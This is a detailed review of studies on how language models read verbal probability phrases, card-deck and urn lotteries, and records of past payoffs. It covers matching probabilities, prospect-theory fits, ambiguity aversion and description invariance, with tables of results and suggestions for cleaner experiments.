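When asked what probability a phrase such as "likely" means, models give answers close to people's. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for the probability of an event described by each phrase. The prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 on the scale and asked for a single whole number. Each model answered ten times per phrase. The researchers compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

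On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people do. They gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the values one would expect, with hardly any variation. They gave most other phrases somewhat higher values than the human averages. The gap may have been slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

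"Possible" stands out, with an average of about 51 for models and 37 for people. It is also the phrase on which the models disagree most. People disagree about it too, and their answers cluster near zero and near 50. Both readings are reasonable, since "it is possible" can mean only that the chance isn't zero, or that the thing may well happen. The human average is therefore a poor benchmark, and it differs a lot between studies: 37, the 42 cited above, and 60 in a set of human values that appears below. The models' average falls between the lowest and highest of these.

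Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers steadier, but several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models became much less steady on "possible". Explaining occasionally led a model away from the task. In one trial on "almost certain", the small model gpt-oss-20b estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing and answered 1%.

Petridis and colleagues also ran a round trip from numbers to words and back. They gave a model a number between 0 and 100, asked for a word or short phrase that described that probability, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials. Two reference points help in reading it:

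- A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.
- A model that only ever gives k different numbers can't do better than 25/k, even if it spaces them perfectly. With 15 different numbers, that comes to 1.67.

GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers and had the lowest error, 4.49. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 6.63. GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had errors between 26 and 28, worse than always answering 50. Mistral-7B's result was indistinguishable from random pairing in the test. The error seems to depend on model size, since it rises from 4.6 for GPT-5 to 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano.

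A good round trip shows that a model's words and numbers agree when someone asks about them directly, but not that the model uses the words that way in other tasks. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the phrases that models attach to their own answers. They compiled the numerical values people give to 115 phrases and checked whether these values predicted which answers were right. The values often did so to some extent, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems they predicted worse than chance. Duan, Liu and colleagues also report that models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do, which fits the high stated value of 51.

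### What models' choices imply

The results differ when models choose between lotteries. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first measured models' attitudes to risk with numerical chances. They then found the probability that matched each of 14 phrases, and finally repeated the original risk test with phrases in place of the numbers.

In the matching stage, option K offered a stated chance of winning $100, and option U offered the same $100 with a phrase, as in "likely to win $100". The stated chance took ten values from 5% to 95%, in steps of ten. Wang and colleagues repeated each choice 256 times and looked for the chance at which the model took the numerical option half the time, or 128 times. This point usually falls between two of the tested chances, so they drew a straight line between them. If the model takes the numerical option c₁ times at chance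 p₁ and c₂ times at the next chance p₂, with 128 between the two counts, the matching probability is

p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (128 − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

Suppose a model takes the numerical option 100 times at 45% and 150 times at 55%. The matching probability is then 45 + 10 × 28/50 = 50.6%.

The table gives the results for five of the phrases, in per cent. The human values are the meanings people stated, which Wang and colleagues took from a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues.

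| | almost certain | very likely | likely | possible | unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (stated) | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 58.0 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.8 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7 | 67.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.5 | 82.8 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 3.3 |
| gpt-5-mini | 97.5 | 67.8 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
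| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 97.2 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Every model matches "likely" to a probability well below 80%, and gpt-5-mini, from OpenAI, is indifferent between "likely" and a 50% chance. Three models match "possible" to about 4% and the other four to between 36% and 55%, a split similar to the one among people. The prompt may have encouraged the low reading, because "possible to win $100" is true of any lottery that includes that prize.

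The lowest figures are less exact than they look. No numerical option offered a chance below 5%, so a value such as 2.9% must rest on an assumption about how models would choose below that level. The figures are consistent with a straight line from zero choices of the numerical option at 0% to the observed share at 5%. On that assumption, a model that always chose the 5% ticket over the phrase would score exactly 2.5%, which is Gemini-2.5-Flash's score for "highly unlikely". On the same assumption, the 4.2% for gpt-5-mini on "possible" means that it chose the 5% ticket in about 59% of trials, and the 4.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on "likely" means about 52%.

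These are close to even splits. If the models took the numerical ticket nearly every time once its chance rose to 15%, the matching probability is about 5%. But if they still split their choices at 15%, 25% and 35%, a few different answers could have raised the estimate a lot. The counts at each chance would show which happened. There is some reason to suspect the second, because Wang and colleagues abandoned an earlier set of longer phrases after finding that a model's choices could cross the halfway mark several times.

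That may explain the strangest result in the table. Qwen2.5-7B matches "likely" to 5% and "unlikely" to 20%, which implies that it would choose a ticket that is unlikely to win over one that is likely to win. The model probably doesn't take "likely" to mean a low chance, since it matches "very likely" to 67%. A tendency to avoid vague phrases doesn't explain the result either, because "unlikely" is also vague.

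Two features of the design could also have pushed the figures down. First, the numerical chance was always in option K, which the prompt listed first. A model that favoured the first option, or the letter K, would accept the number at lower chances and so appear to undervalue every phrase. Second, Wang and colleagues restricted the models' reasoning. They told the five open models not to reason and to output only a label, and they let gpt-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but forbade them to compute expected values, because many models otherwise do so and always pick the higher one, which would hide any attitude to risk. But a model that calculates has to turn "likely" into a number first, so its choices should follow its stated meaning for the phrase more closely. The results therefore describe quick or restricted choices by models from 2025 and earlier.

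### Phrases in a full test of risk attitudes

The final stage tests whether phrases change a model's measured attitude to risk after adjusting for how the model interprets them. This design is good in principle because if a model values "unlikely" the same as a 20% chance, replacing 20% with "unlikely" should not change its choices, whether the 20% reflects how it interprets the word or an aversion to vagueness.

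The risk test has 35 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, which Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for people and published in 2010. Wang and colleagues fitted the answers with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people choose under risk. It has three parameters:

- σ sets the curvature of value. A gain of x dollars is worth x^σ, so a value below 1 means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
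- λ is loss aversion, the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain.
- γ governs decision weights, the weights that stated chances actually receive. A chance p gets the weight w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). At γ = 1 the weight equals the chance. Below 1, small chances get too much weight, and above 1 they get too little.

After the numerical baseline, Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with phrases in the safer option, then the riskier option, then both, and refitted the parameters each time for the five open models. Each lottery has two outcomes, so they needed pairs of phrases, and they rescaled the two matching probabilities to add up to 100%. They conclude that the parameters are unstable when phrases are used, more so in the smaller models. The value of σ mostly changed moderately, while λ and γ changed a great deal. For comparison, people have a γ of 0.685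 when the questions use numbers.

But some phrases implied different chances from the numbers they replaced. For Llama-3.1-8B, "very unlikely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%. Their matching probabilities are 31.3% and 87.9%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 31.3 / (31.3 + 87.9) = 26% and 74%. The next table shows this calculation for every model, beside the fitted γ.

| Model | 10% became | 30% became | γ, numbers only | γ, phrases in safer option | γ, phrases in riskier option | γ, phrases in both |
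|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 32% | 0.753 | 0.755 | 1.020 | 1.478 |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 30% | 0.577 | 0.535 | 1.413 | 1.332 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 30% | 3.645 | 0.985 | 1.035 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11% | 32% | 0.896 | 0.983 | 1.455 | 1.742 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 29% | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.614 | 0.664 |

The 30% chances changed little when a phrase replaced the number. The 10% chances more than doubled for three of the five models, and for Qwen2.5-32B the phrase for 10% ("somewhat likely") had a higher matching probability than the phrase for 30%.

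This changes the questions considerably. The first question offers a choice between a safer lottery, with a 30% chance of $40 and otherwise $10, and a riskier one, with a 10% chance of $68 and otherwise $5. Their expected values are $19 and $11.30. With the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B itself matches to the phrases, they become about $19.70 and $21.50, so the riskier lottery has the higher expected value. In the numerical version, a risk-neutral chooser would take the riskier lottery only once its top prize had risen from $68 to $150.

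Wang and colleagues used the rescaled chances in the new fits. That corrects for the change if the model treats "very unlikely" as 26% in this setting, which nobody has checked. Llama-3.1-8B's two matching probabilities add up to 119%, and it may not scale both of them down as the formula does. The new questions also cover a narrower range of chances, only 26% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore reveal little about the weight it gives to small chances, and γ depends heavily on that weight.

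The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Leaving aside Qwen2.5-7B, putting phrases into the safer option moved γ by less than 0.1 in every model. The safer option has 10% chances too, but there they decide only between $40 and $30, so misstating them hardly matters. In the riskier option they decide between $5 and a prize of up to $1,700, and that is where γ moved by 0.2 to 0.85. The shifts are largest where a misstated chance does the most damage. (The same pattern would appear if models simply minded vagueness more when the stakes were higher.)

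Qwen2.5-14B is the main evidence on the other side. Its phrases kept the chances almost intact, at 11% and 32%, yet its γ still rose from 0.896 to 1.742. By the formula above, the decision weight of a 10% chance falls from about 12% to 2%, so the model goes from slightly overweighting long shots to strongly underweighting them. However, prospect theory already described this model's choices badly when the chances were given as numbers. Wang and colleagues call a fit unreliable if its average error in predicting choice frequencies exceeds 0.20, and they doubt the theory's use for a model if a measure of its improvement over guessing falls below 0.10. Qwen2.5-14B's baseline had an error of 0.257 and an improvement of 0.067, so its starting γ is unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B's substitutions were also accurate, but the theory explained almost nothing about its choices once phrases replaced the numbers.

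Only Mistral-7B had an acceptable fit both with numbers alone and with phrases in both options, but replacing the numbers with phrases had changed its 10% chance to 22%. No model therefore had acceptable fits in both cases and phrases that preserved the original chances.

The loss aversion figures are harder still to interpret, because a change in λ needn't mean that the model weighs losses differently. In one round, Wang and colleagues put phrases only into questions about gains. Mistral-7B's λ fell from 0.570 to 0.010, the lowest value the fit reached for any model, although the questions about losses hadn't changed. Its fitted σ and γ changed slightly, which can also change λ. The prompts also included a record of the model's earlier decisions, so phrases in one question could affect its answers to another.

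### Do "likely" and "unlikely" add up?

There is a way to look for a dislike of vagueness without knowing how a model reads a phrase. It comes from research on events with unknown chances. Whatever probability a chooser gives to an event, the probability that it fails to happen must be the rest. Someone who doesn't mind vagueness will therefore have matching probabilities for the event and its opposite that add up to 1. Someone who dislikes vagueness marks down both bets, and the sum falls short. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, write the shortfall for an event E as

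1 − m(E) − m(not E),

where m is the matching probability. For bets on gains, a positive result indicates ambiguity aversion. The chooser's beliefs drop out of the calculation, and so does the attitude to risk.

For gpt-5-mini, the values for "likely" and "unlikely" are 50.1% and 2.9%, which add up to 53%, 47 points short of 100%. The sum is below 100% for all seven models. It is 25% for Qwen2.5-7B, 48% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 61% and 68% for the two larger Qwen models, 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Mistral-7B. Adding "very" to both words raises the sum for every model except Mistral-7B, including to 70% for gpt-5-mini.

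But "likely" and "unlikely" describe two separate tickets, not an event and its opposite, so a chooser could consistently read them as 70% and 20%. The shortfall therefore has to be compared with what the phrases mean to the chooser. Petridis and colleagues added up the stated meanings of opposite phrases. For "likely" and "unlikely", the sum was about 96% across their 19 models, against 85% in the human averages of Mosteller and Youtz. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the models' sum was also about 96%. If gpt-5-mini reads the words as those models do, its reading accounts for only 4 of the 47 points in its shortfall.

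The ticket prices above allow a rough version of the same check for people. Participants who read numbers asked 120.5 pence for a 50% chance and 153.8 pence for a 75% chance, so the 140.3 pence asked for "likely" corresponds to a chance of about 65%. The same method puts "unlikely" at 16%. The two add up to 81%, compared with 96% for the phrase group's stated meanings. This 15-point gap is a modest discount for vagueness, with a margin of error of perhaps ten points, and is far smaller than the discount gpt-5-mini's choices suggest.

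A strong dislike of vagueness would fit what Tak and colleagues found with urns, where most of their models nearly always avoided unknown odds. The results for "unlikely" fit less well. Baillon and colleagues note that people tend to lose their dislike of vagueness when the chance of winning is small, and often come to prefer the vague option. Four of the seven models matched "unlikely" to about 20% or more, but gpt-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-32B did the reverse of what people tend to do, choosing a 5% ticket over an "unlikely" one in most trials. A model that assumed the worst about every phrase might do this, and so might one that simply reacts to a discouraging word, which would be a true format effect.

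The comparison also combines two very different experiments. Neither gpt-5-mini nor any Gemini model was among the 19. Petridis and colleagues asked for a number on a defined scale, while Wang and colleagues asked for a choice about money and restricted the reasoning. A bias towards the option listed first would lower both matching probabilities, as would a dislike of vagueness, so the two could not be told apart. A sum near 100% also doesn't show that a model interprets the phrases sensibly, because a model that treated every phrase as a 50% chance would have a sum of exactly 100%. Mistral-7B has the sum closest to 100% of the seven, but its matching probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" are only 19 points apart.

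Testing one model with one ticket would avoid most of these problems. The experimenter could describe the ticket as likely to win, then offer $100 if it wins in one conversation and $100 if it loses in another. The model would choose between each bet and a range of numerical chances of winning $100, with the options in both orders. The ticket's chances of winning and losing must add up to 100% however the model interprets "likely", so if the numerical chances it treated as equivalent added up to less, that would point to vagueness or wording. Adding a definition to the prompt, such as "likely, which here means exactly 70%", would remove the vagueness. If the model still chose differently from when it read "70%" alone, the wording would be the cause.

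## What happens when the chance must be read off a deck of cards, an urn or past draws?

Unlike "likely", "30 winning cards in a deck of 100" is exact, and anyone can divide 30 by 100. But the phrase describes only the deck, so the chooser can infer a 30% chance of winning only by also assuming that the draw is fair. If the dealer has put a winning card on top and deals from the top, the chance is 100%.

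"30% chance of $20" states the chance directly, though the chooser must still trust whoever wrote it. The deck text gives only the deck's contents, so the chooser must also assume a fair draw. If a model chooses differently between the two, the cause could be the format or doubt about the draw. Objective lotteries were meant to keep such doubt out of the measurement.

### The belief in a fair draw

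The chance of winning is the sum of each winning card's chance of being drawn. If 30 of 100 cards win and every card is equally likely, that is 30 × 1/100 = 30%. If the chooser is instead 90% sure that the draw is fair and thinks the dealer otherwise makes sure players lose, the chance is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 0% = 27%, although the text hasn't changed.

Even if nobody has shuffled the deck, a chooser who knows nothing about the order of the cards may think each is equally likely to be on top, and so arrive at 30%. That 30% is the chooser's own opinion, which makes the deck a horse lottery in Anscombe and Aumann's terms, like a race between 100 horses of which 30 pay. As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* points out, their theory assumes lotteries with objective probabilities from the start. Their roulette wheel avoids the problem because it only illustrates those probabilities and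 so can't be biased.

Real devices need an argument. *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) gives the example of a poker broadcast that put a player's chance of winning at 14%, because 6 of the 44 remaining cards would win him the hand. The figure relies on a thorough shuffle, after which every order of the cards is equally likely or at least everyone treats it so. (Some theorists avoid the wheel altogether. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) defines mixtures of bets from the agent's preferences alone, without an objective device. But that doesn't give an experimenter a lottery whose chance is known in advance.)

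Experiments with language models usually involve no real deck, and the model shouldn't simulate the draw itself. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to answer "1" 40% of the time and split the other 60% between "0" and "2" in varying proportions. Whenever "1" was the most likely of the three answers, the models gave it almost every time. If a model draws from an imaginary deck in this way, the lottery's actual chances differ from those in the text. A program outside the model should make the draw, and the prompt should mention this.

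### Urns with unknown contents

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice between bets on two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if the drawn ball matches the colour the person chose. According to *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* (2007), most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the 50–50 urn.

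No single probability fits that pattern, because red and black would each need a chance below one half in the unknown urn. The pattern is common but not universal. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments in which the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Einhorn and Hogarth's 1985 explanation that a person's best estimate of the chance of red in the unknown urn may well be 0.5, but held with little confidence.

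None of this violates description invariance, because the two urns are different options, not one option in two formats. The unknown urn has no stated chance to rewrite in another format. Some designs give partial information about the chances. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), people see one event with a known chance of 1/3 and two others whose chances are unknown but add up to 2/3. A description of a deck is also incomplete if it lists the cards but doesn't explain how one is drawn, though most readers will assume a random draw without noticing.

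Models might not easily fill in a missing chance, judging by how they treat Ellsberg's urns. In the urn test by Tak and colleagues, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red paid the same amount from either. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B at first seemed unaffected by the missing information, but its choices largely followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns.

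This result is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks. In the published sample prompt only red wins, so a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would also avoid it. The contradiction Ellsberg pointed out appears only if the model also avoids the unknown urn when black wins. The prompt also labels the urns "Known" and "Unknown", which may be enough to determine the choice of a model trained on text about Ellsberg's experiment. The prompt can't show a format effect either, because it describes the known urn as both "50/50" and "25 RED + 25 BLACK" on the same line.

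### Ten boxes and a coin

No published experiment seems to have offered models the same lottery both as a percentage and as a deck, an urn or a set of boxes. None of the five wordings that Mikaelson and colleagues tried involves a physical device.

Decks and urns do appear in tests of probability judgement. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two decks, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and one with a third. Someone picks a deck at random and draws four cards, three of them marked X, and the model has to give the odds that they came from the deck with more X cards, which are 4 to 1. In *CogBench* (2024), another person spins a wheel of ten sections to select an urn and then randomly picks a ball from it. Both prompts specify in a few words that the draw is random. But they ask for a probability, not a choice between lotteries, and a model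 that calculates the probability correctly could still choose differently when a lottery's chances are presented as a deck.

The closest test of choice is in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a version of the Cambridge Gambling Task. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a gold coin hidden at random in one of them. The player guesses the colour of the box that hides the coin and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score, winning or losing the amount of the bet. Over 64 rounds, the split between the colours varies from 6:4 to 9:1.

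All five models named the more common colour nearly every time, while people often failed to, especially at 6 against 4. So the models could read the better odds off the boxes. Their bets, however, varied much less with the odds than people's did:

- OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their score at every split.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bet more than 60%.
- GPT-4o generally stayed below 50%.
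- Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30%, with a noticeable rise when the odds were best.

People bet around 25% when the odds were weak and much more when they were strong.

A model can take the boxes into account and still bet the same amount at every split. If p is the share of boxes in the chosen colour, a bet of b points gains (2p − 1) × b on average. This average gain is positive at every split, so a risk-neutral player bets the maximum each time, roughly as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did. A player whose utility is the logarithm of the score should bet a fraction 2p − 1 of that score, which is 20% at 6 boxes in 10 and 80% at 9 in 10. GPT-4o's steady, moderate bets fit neither rule. It might have used the boxes to pick a colour but hardly at all to size its bet.

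Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with the same chances written as "60%" and "90%", so their results can't show whether the boxes caused that behaviour. They tested 19 variants of the task on GPT-4o, changing the scores, the setting or the model's role but not the form of the chances, and its behaviour stayed much the same. The prompts also listed the outcomes of earlier rounds, so a run of bad luck could have affected a model's confidence in the next draw.

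### A test that would isolate the deck

A matched experiment wouldn't be hard to run. It could use the procedure of Mikaelson and colleagues, with eleven sure amounts spread around the lottery's expected value and 50 repeats of each choice. The lottery would pay 20 Tokens with a chance of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, all of which a deck of ten cards can represent exactly. Each lottery would come in seven versions:

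- a percentage, with a sentence explaining that a computer program decides the outcome at random
- a deck of 10, 100 or 1,000 cards, with a sentence explaining that the program draws one card and that every card is equally likely
- the same three decks without any sentence about the draw

That makes 7 × 4 × 11 × 50 = 15,400 calls for each model. The order of the options should vary. The winning colour should vary too, because Li and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose red boxes and DeepSeek-R1 tended to choose blue ones.

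Leaving out the sentence about the draw tests whether the model assumes the draw is fair. If it treats the decks like the percentage only when that sentence is included, it doesn't assume that an unexplained draw is fair, which is compatible with a stable utility. If it still treats them differently when the draw is explicitly fair, description invariance fails. Varying the deck size can reveal a bias towards large numbers, like the one that leads people to prefer a bowl with more red jelly beans. A model with this bias would value 300 winning cards in 1,000 above 3 in 10. It would also help to ask the model, in a separate conversation, for its chance of winning in each version. If it answers 30% every time and still chooses differently, bad arithmetic isn't the reason.

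The experiment also needs to run the percentage version twice, to see how much two certainty equivalents differ when nothing has changed. For Claude Opus 5 and an even gamble, the standard error of 0.044 Tokens calculated earlier gives a standard error of 0.044 × √2 = 0.062 Tokens for the difference between two identical runs. A difference of 0.1 Tokens between the percentage and deck versions would therefore be within the usual variation between runs, but a difference of 0.3 Tokens would be well outside it.

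### From stated chances to past payoffs

A record of past payoffs is further removed from a stated chance than a deck is, because it shows only the outcomes, not what they were drawn from or how. Psychologists have found that people can choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its outcomes instead of reading its chances. This difference is called the description–experience gap. Ge and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models and called it the description–history gap, because their models read a finished record instead of sampling the gamble themselves.

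They tested 20 models, including six intermediate training stages of one model family, and 360 people in the United States. There were three pairs of options, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. In the gain versions, the choices were:

- 100 with a chance of 33%, or 96 with a chance of 34%
- 5,000 with a chance of 80%, or 3,500 for certain
- 7 with a chance of 10%, or 4 with a chance of 20%

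The prompt either stated these chances or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, which a computer had drawn using the same chances. Each pair of options had four sets of lists at each length. The prompts also used two orders of the options and three instructions about explaining the choice, which made 324 questions in total. Each model answered every question ten times.

Ge and colleagues compared each model's choice rates with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected value. Over all the questions, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, a group that includes GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. (Ge and colleagues trace the split between the two kinds of model mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.)

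When records replaced the stated chances, all the leading models' choices moved away from expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a great deal. People's choices, by contrast, moved closer to expected value. The paper's summary that reasoning models behave similarly in both conditions holds best for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the smaller open models, including those trained to reason, also shifted a great deal.

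### What the fitted parameters show

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. As before, σ is the curvature of value, γ governs the decision weights, and both equal 1 for a risk-neutral agent. Two more parameters, one for gains and one for losses, measure how decisively the choices follow the fitted values. They run from 0.01, where each choice is practically a coin toss, to 1,000. The last column of the table is the square root of the published mean squared error, which gives the typical distance between the fitted and actual choice rates.

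| | σ | γ | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, stated chances | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1, records | 1.01 | 0.99 | 460 | 1,000 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1, stated chances | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1, records | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 39 | 33 |
| People, stated chances | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 6 |
| People, records | 0.98 | 0.92 | 7 | 7 | 15 |

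GPT-5.1 probably doesn't become closer to risk-neutral when it reads records, although the estimates make it look that way. With stated chances, there are only three pairs of options, which are too few to determine σ and γ. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ in that condition runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. An alternative fit in the same paper gives a σ of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16. Both fits succeed because they rank the options in all three pairs as expected value does. The records offer many more distinct comparisons, which narrows the interval for σ to between 0.99 and 1.03. Both rows for GPT-5.1 are therefore compatible with a model that always takes the option with the higher average.

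In the table, GPT-4.1's choices track the fitted values for gains when the chances are stated, but for losses when they must be read from records. σ and γ don't describe this change. When decisiveness is 0.01, the fit predicts a choice rate of about one half whatever σ and γ are. Decisiveness is that low for losses with stated chances and for gains with records, so the two values are determined only by choices about gains in the first condition and only by choices about losses in the second. Comparing a σ of 0.79 with one of 1.53 therefore mixes up the effect of records with the effect of losses. The fit is also poor in both conditions.

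Choices that look random may not be. Conversational models often based their choice on the order in which the options appeared. If the fit averages over both orders, a model that always took the first option would choose each lottery exactly half the time.

### Is a record another way of stating a chance?

A record of past draws gives only an estimate of the chance that an option pays. If that chance is p, the share of wins in n draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for 20 draws and 5 for 100. Ge and colleagues explain their design with an example that illustrates the problem, in which a 70% chance of $100 appears next to a record of 15 wins in 20 draws, or 75%.

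In their three pairs, errors of this size often change which option looks better. The last two columns of the next table give the probability that the option with the lower expected value has the higher average in the records, assuming independent draws for each option.

| Choice | Expected values | 20 payoffs | 100 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 33%, or 96 at 34% | 33 and 32.64 | 46% | 47% |
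| 5,000 at 80%, or 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | 9% | under 1% |
| 7 at 10%, or 4 at 20% | 0.70 and 0.80 | 41% | 34% |

A risk-neutral chooser that read the records perfectly would therefore pick the option with the higher true expected value only about 70% of the time. Its choices would differ greatly between stated chances and records of past draws, even though it was being consistent.

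How much of the measured gap sampling error explains depends on whether the benchmark, an expected-value agent, uses the true chances or the averages in the records. Ge and colleagues don't specify which. If it uses the true chances, any model that reads the records competently, including GPT-5.1, should have moved well away from the benchmark. GPT-5.1 hardly moved, so the benchmark probably uses the records. In that case sampling error can't account for the shift in conversational models, because they were given the same records the benchmark used. The records also make the closest choice easier. The true expected values of a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96 differ by 0.36, but the averages of two 20-payoff records typically differ by about 12.

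A careful reader might still choose the option with the lower average, because 20 draws don't settle a chance. Suppose one option paid 7 in 2 of 20 draws and the other paid 4 in 4 of 20, matching their true chances of 10% and 20%. The averages are 0.70 and 0.80. A reader who starts out thinking every chance equally likely should estimate each option's chance as (wins + 1)/(draws + 2), which gives 3/22 and 5/22. The options are then worth 7 × 3/22 = 0.95 and 4 × 5/22 = 0.91, so this reader takes the 7. If told the true chances, the same reader would take the 4. This doesn't violate description invariance, because the reader's utility is the same in both cases and only its information differs. With 10 and 20 wins in 100 draws each, the estimates are close enough to the true chances that the reader takes the 4 again.

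The leading conversational models strayed further from expected value with 20 payoffs than with 100, which fits the explanation that they were allowing for limited evidence. It also counts against the idea that they lose track of long lists, since they would then have strayed further with 100. But allowing for limited evidence changes only fairly close choices, and the shift in these models was large. Their sensitivity to the order of the options suggests that much of the shift comes from cruder causes. GPT-5.1, which saw the same records, largely avoided the shift.

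The prompt also introduced the options only as "histories of past payoffs". It left out what a choice would pay and whether future payoffs would come from the same source. Adding the sentence "You will receive one of these 20 payoffs, picked at random" would fix both problems. The record would then work like a deck of 20 cards. With 14 wins among the 20, the chance of winning would be exactly 70%, and a model that chose differently when the prompt stated the chance as "70%" would violate description invariance.

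## Why are some models steadier across formats, and can the effect be removed?

A model that converted equivalent descriptions of a chance to the same number before choosing would pass all these tests. It would read "30%", "3 in 10" or a fair draw from a deck with 30 winning cards in 100 as 0.3, multiply 0.3 by the prize, and compare the result with the sure amount. The format could then change its choice only if the model misread the chance.

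Mikaelson and colleagues think this is roughly why newer models are steadier, since a judgement may change with how someone puts the question but a calculation doesn't. However, their explanation ties steadiness to risk neutrality, and a model can be steady without being risk neutral. It could put the 0.3 into an expected utility formula with a curved utility and be just as steady while turning down good gambles. Risk neutrality results when a model treats the payoffs themselves as its utilities, so it's a sign that the model is calculating, but it isn't the cause of the steadiness.

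### Steadier and closer to neutral

Fifteen OpenAI models, spanning three sizes and five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, faced the even gamble for 20 Tokens. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Over the same generations, the models' answers to a repeated prompt varied less. Their certainty equivalents also changed less when the researchers swapped the options, changed the form of the answer, listed the sure amounts together or asked for reasoning first.

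The smaller models approached neutral less directly. The smallest size, nano, fell from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4, and the middle size, mini, went from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6 every size was within half a Token of neutral. Both smaller sizes also became less steady across formats at GPT-5.4, interrupting the trend. Nano, at least, was also far from neutral in that generation, as the explanation predicts.

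None of these runs changed the wording of the chances. Mikaelson and colleagues tested rewordings only on four models from 2026, three of which hardly reacted, so their results can't show whether sensitivity to probability format changed across generations. Much besides calculation also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6.

A more direct test is to make the calculation easier. Early models came closer to risk-neutral when prompted to reason before answering, and also when shown all eleven sure amounts at once. The reasoning result is better evidence because the middle of the list is 10, which is also the gamble's expected value. A model that switched halfway down the list would therefore look risk-neutral without calculating anything.

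*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports the same contrast between older and newer models. GPT-4o-mini gambled in 83% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 54% when it had the lower one, while GPT-5.2 gambled in 99% and 3%. When the two options had equal expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled in 28% of trials, so it was still somewhat cautious when expected value didn't favor either option.

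### Older models could calculate too

Most older models could already calculate expected values, so learning to calculate probably doesn't explain why newer models are steadier. Mikaelson and colleagues used two other language models to classify the written reasoning in 13,538 responses where a model had picked the option with the lower expected value, either in the Token game with money attached or in a realistic scenario. All but three of the models studied had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these responses, and the figure was rarely wrong. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's lower-value choices, except in the GLM family, where it explained up to 11%.

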